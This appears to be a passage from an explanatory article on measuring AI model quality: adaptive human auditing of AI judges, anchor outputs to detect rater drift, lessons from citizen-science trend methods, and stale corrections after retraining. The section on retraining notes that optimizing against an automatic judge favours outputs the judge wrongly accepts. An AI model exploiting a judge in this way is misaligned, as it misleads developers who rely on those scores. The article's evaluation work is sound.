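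For a yes-or-no label with probability m of a yes, the standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)), measures the uncertainty. An output with a 50% chance of acceptance scores 0.5 and one with a 99% chance scores about 0.1, so humans would check the first about five times as often. The analysis then weights each human correction by the inverse of the output's probability of being checked, so that outputs checked less often are not underrepresented.

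In a simulation with three judges and 10,000 items, about 20% of them checked by humans, this method needed 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform auditing to reach an interval six percentage points wide. Choosing outputs where the judges were unsure did about as well as uniform auditing, and choosing those where they disagreed did markedly worse. Judges can disagree when the human verdict is obvious, or agree when people are divided, so their disagreement is not necessarily a good guide to which outputs humans should check.

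Gao and colleagues gave a fifth of the simulated items much more uncertain human labels than the rest. If all items had been equally uncertain, choosing among them would have brought no benefit.

They also used real Chatbot Arena data to estimate how often an AI judge agreed with people. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. This 21% reduction is relative to a method that also chose its items adaptively, not to uniform auditing.

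The method lets a developer watch the results as they come in and stop once they are precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. However, its interval was wider at the end of the simulation, at 5.4 points compared with 3.4 for one calculated only once.

The guarantees hold only if every output has some chance of being checked by a human and the mix of outputs stays the same throughout. They also assume that human labels contain no errors, which is doubtful for preferences because people often change their answers when asked again.

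Measuring rare harms still takes many labels. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one harmful output on average, and measuring the rate to within half its value would take about 15,000 labels. Checking more of the outputs that the judge flags helps only with harms the judge can recognize. If it flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs and humans find no harm in 500 of the others, the 99,000 unflagged outputs could still include nearly 600 harmful ones.

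### Detecting change when recording habits change

A developer who wants to know whether a model is improving has to separate changes in the model from changes in how people rate it. Isaac, van Strien and colleagues (2014), in *Statistics for citizen science*, tested 11 ways of estimating trends from volunteer wildlife records. They simulated ten years of visits to 1,000 sites, with the species present at half of them. The species didn't spread or decline, so a sound method should find a significant trend only 5% of the time. They generated 1,000 datasets with steady recording and 1,000 for each of five changes in recording.

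| Change over ten years | Result | Possible equivalent in feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Visits double | Little effect on most methods | More users leave ratings |
| The mix of sites that volunteers visit shifts | Most methods report more false trends | Ratings move from coding to health questions |
| Short lists rise from 60% to 90% of visits | Methods that ignore effort per visit fail | Users click a thumb instead of filling in a form |
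| Detection probability rises from 40% to 50% | Only the two occupancy models hold up | A new tool helps raters notice harm |
| Half of the other species decline by 30% | Methods that measure effort by list length fail | Raters flag fewer harms because other harms have become rarer |

A simple count of sites with the species failed under almost every change. The most elaborate occupancy model did best overall, but its rate of false trends rose about eightfold when lists became shorter. A simpler occupancy model worked with shorter lists but not with the shift in sites. Most failures got worse with more data, because a larger dataset makes a false trend look more certain.

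In a later article, *10th Anniversary Volume 5*, Isaac reports that when the group first applied the winning model to real records, the results for most species were unusable. Sharing information across years helped, but the group concluded that it couldn't capture every bias without knowing much more about how people had made the records. The group now adds data from systematic surveys.

### Anchor outputs

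Some of the methods that Isaac and colleagues tested use benchmark species, common species that analysts assume have no overall trend. If reports of the benchmarks rise, the analyst attributes the rise to recording effort. Developers could similarly use anchor outputs, saved outputs that raters judge again in every period. Anchors have an advantage over benchmark species because the developer knows the text hasn't changed.

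Suppose satisfaction with a chatbot's current outputs rises from 70% to 76% between two periods, while satisfaction with unchanged anchors rises from 70% to 74%. The raters have become about four points more generous, so only about two points of the six-point rise come from better outputs.

This subtraction assumes the two shifts add, which works less well when the percentages are far apart. If anchors rise from 50% to 60% and current outputs from 90% to 93%, subtraction gives a seven-point decline in the model. On the log-odds scale, however, the raters' shift alone would take 90% to about 93%, so the model may not have changed.

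Detecting small changes also requires many ratings. With 1,000 independent ratings behind each of the four percentages in the first example, the margin of error on the two-point gain is about 5.5 points. Reducing it to two points would take roughly 7,600 ratings per percentage. Using the same raters and anchors in both periods should reduce the margin of error, because some of the variation cancels out.

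Falling anchor ratings can mean that people now expect more. If user satisfaction stays at 70% while ratings of the anchors fall from 70% to 60%, the new model is better by the old standard, but users are no happier. The developer should report both figures, because only adjusting satisfaction for the fall would hide the change in what people want.

Raters should not know which outputs are anchors, and the anchors should cover the same topics and range of quality as real use. The developer can replace a few anchors in each period and keep the rest so that ratings can be compared across periods. Anchors that leak into training data are no longer a fair test of a reward model or an automatic judge, which may have learned the right answers. The developer has to keep anchors out of every training set and hold some in reserve.

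Anchors measure drift among recruited raters but can't show whether ordinary users have changed how they click. To check for such a change, the developer could keep the old model running for a small random share of conversations, so that both models receive feedback in the same period. However, a warmer model could still make satisfied users more willing to click.

### Why corrections go stale after retraining

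Retraining on feedback changes the outputs, so response rates measured before retraining may no longer apply. In the dashboard example, suppose the retrained model has a gentler tone, and the share of dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down falls from 25% to 15%. If satisfaction stays at 60%, thumbs-down clicks fall from 10% to 6% of conversations.

Dividing by the old response rates gives 60% satisfied (5%/8.3%) and 24% dissatisfied (6%/25%). Those figures add up to only 84%, a sign that something has changed. An analyst who rescaled them to 100% would report that satisfaction had risen to 71%.

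The judge's correction can become outdated too. Training a model to score well with an automatic judge also favors outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 88% of outputs and the correction was −6 points, which gave 82%. Suppose the judge accepts 93% of the retrained model's outputs. Reusing the old correction gives 87%, an apparent gain of five points. But if a new human-rated sample puts the correction at −13 points, the true figure is 80%, and the model has become slightly worse.

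Morandi and Viswanathan propose software alarms that prompt a developer to check when the mix of topics changes, feedback on a topic shifts sharply, or more conversations fit no known topic. They haven't tested these alarms on live traffic. An alarm based on clicks also can't distinguish better answers from fewer complaints by dissatisfied users, so the developer needs a new random sample after each major update even if no alarm goes off.
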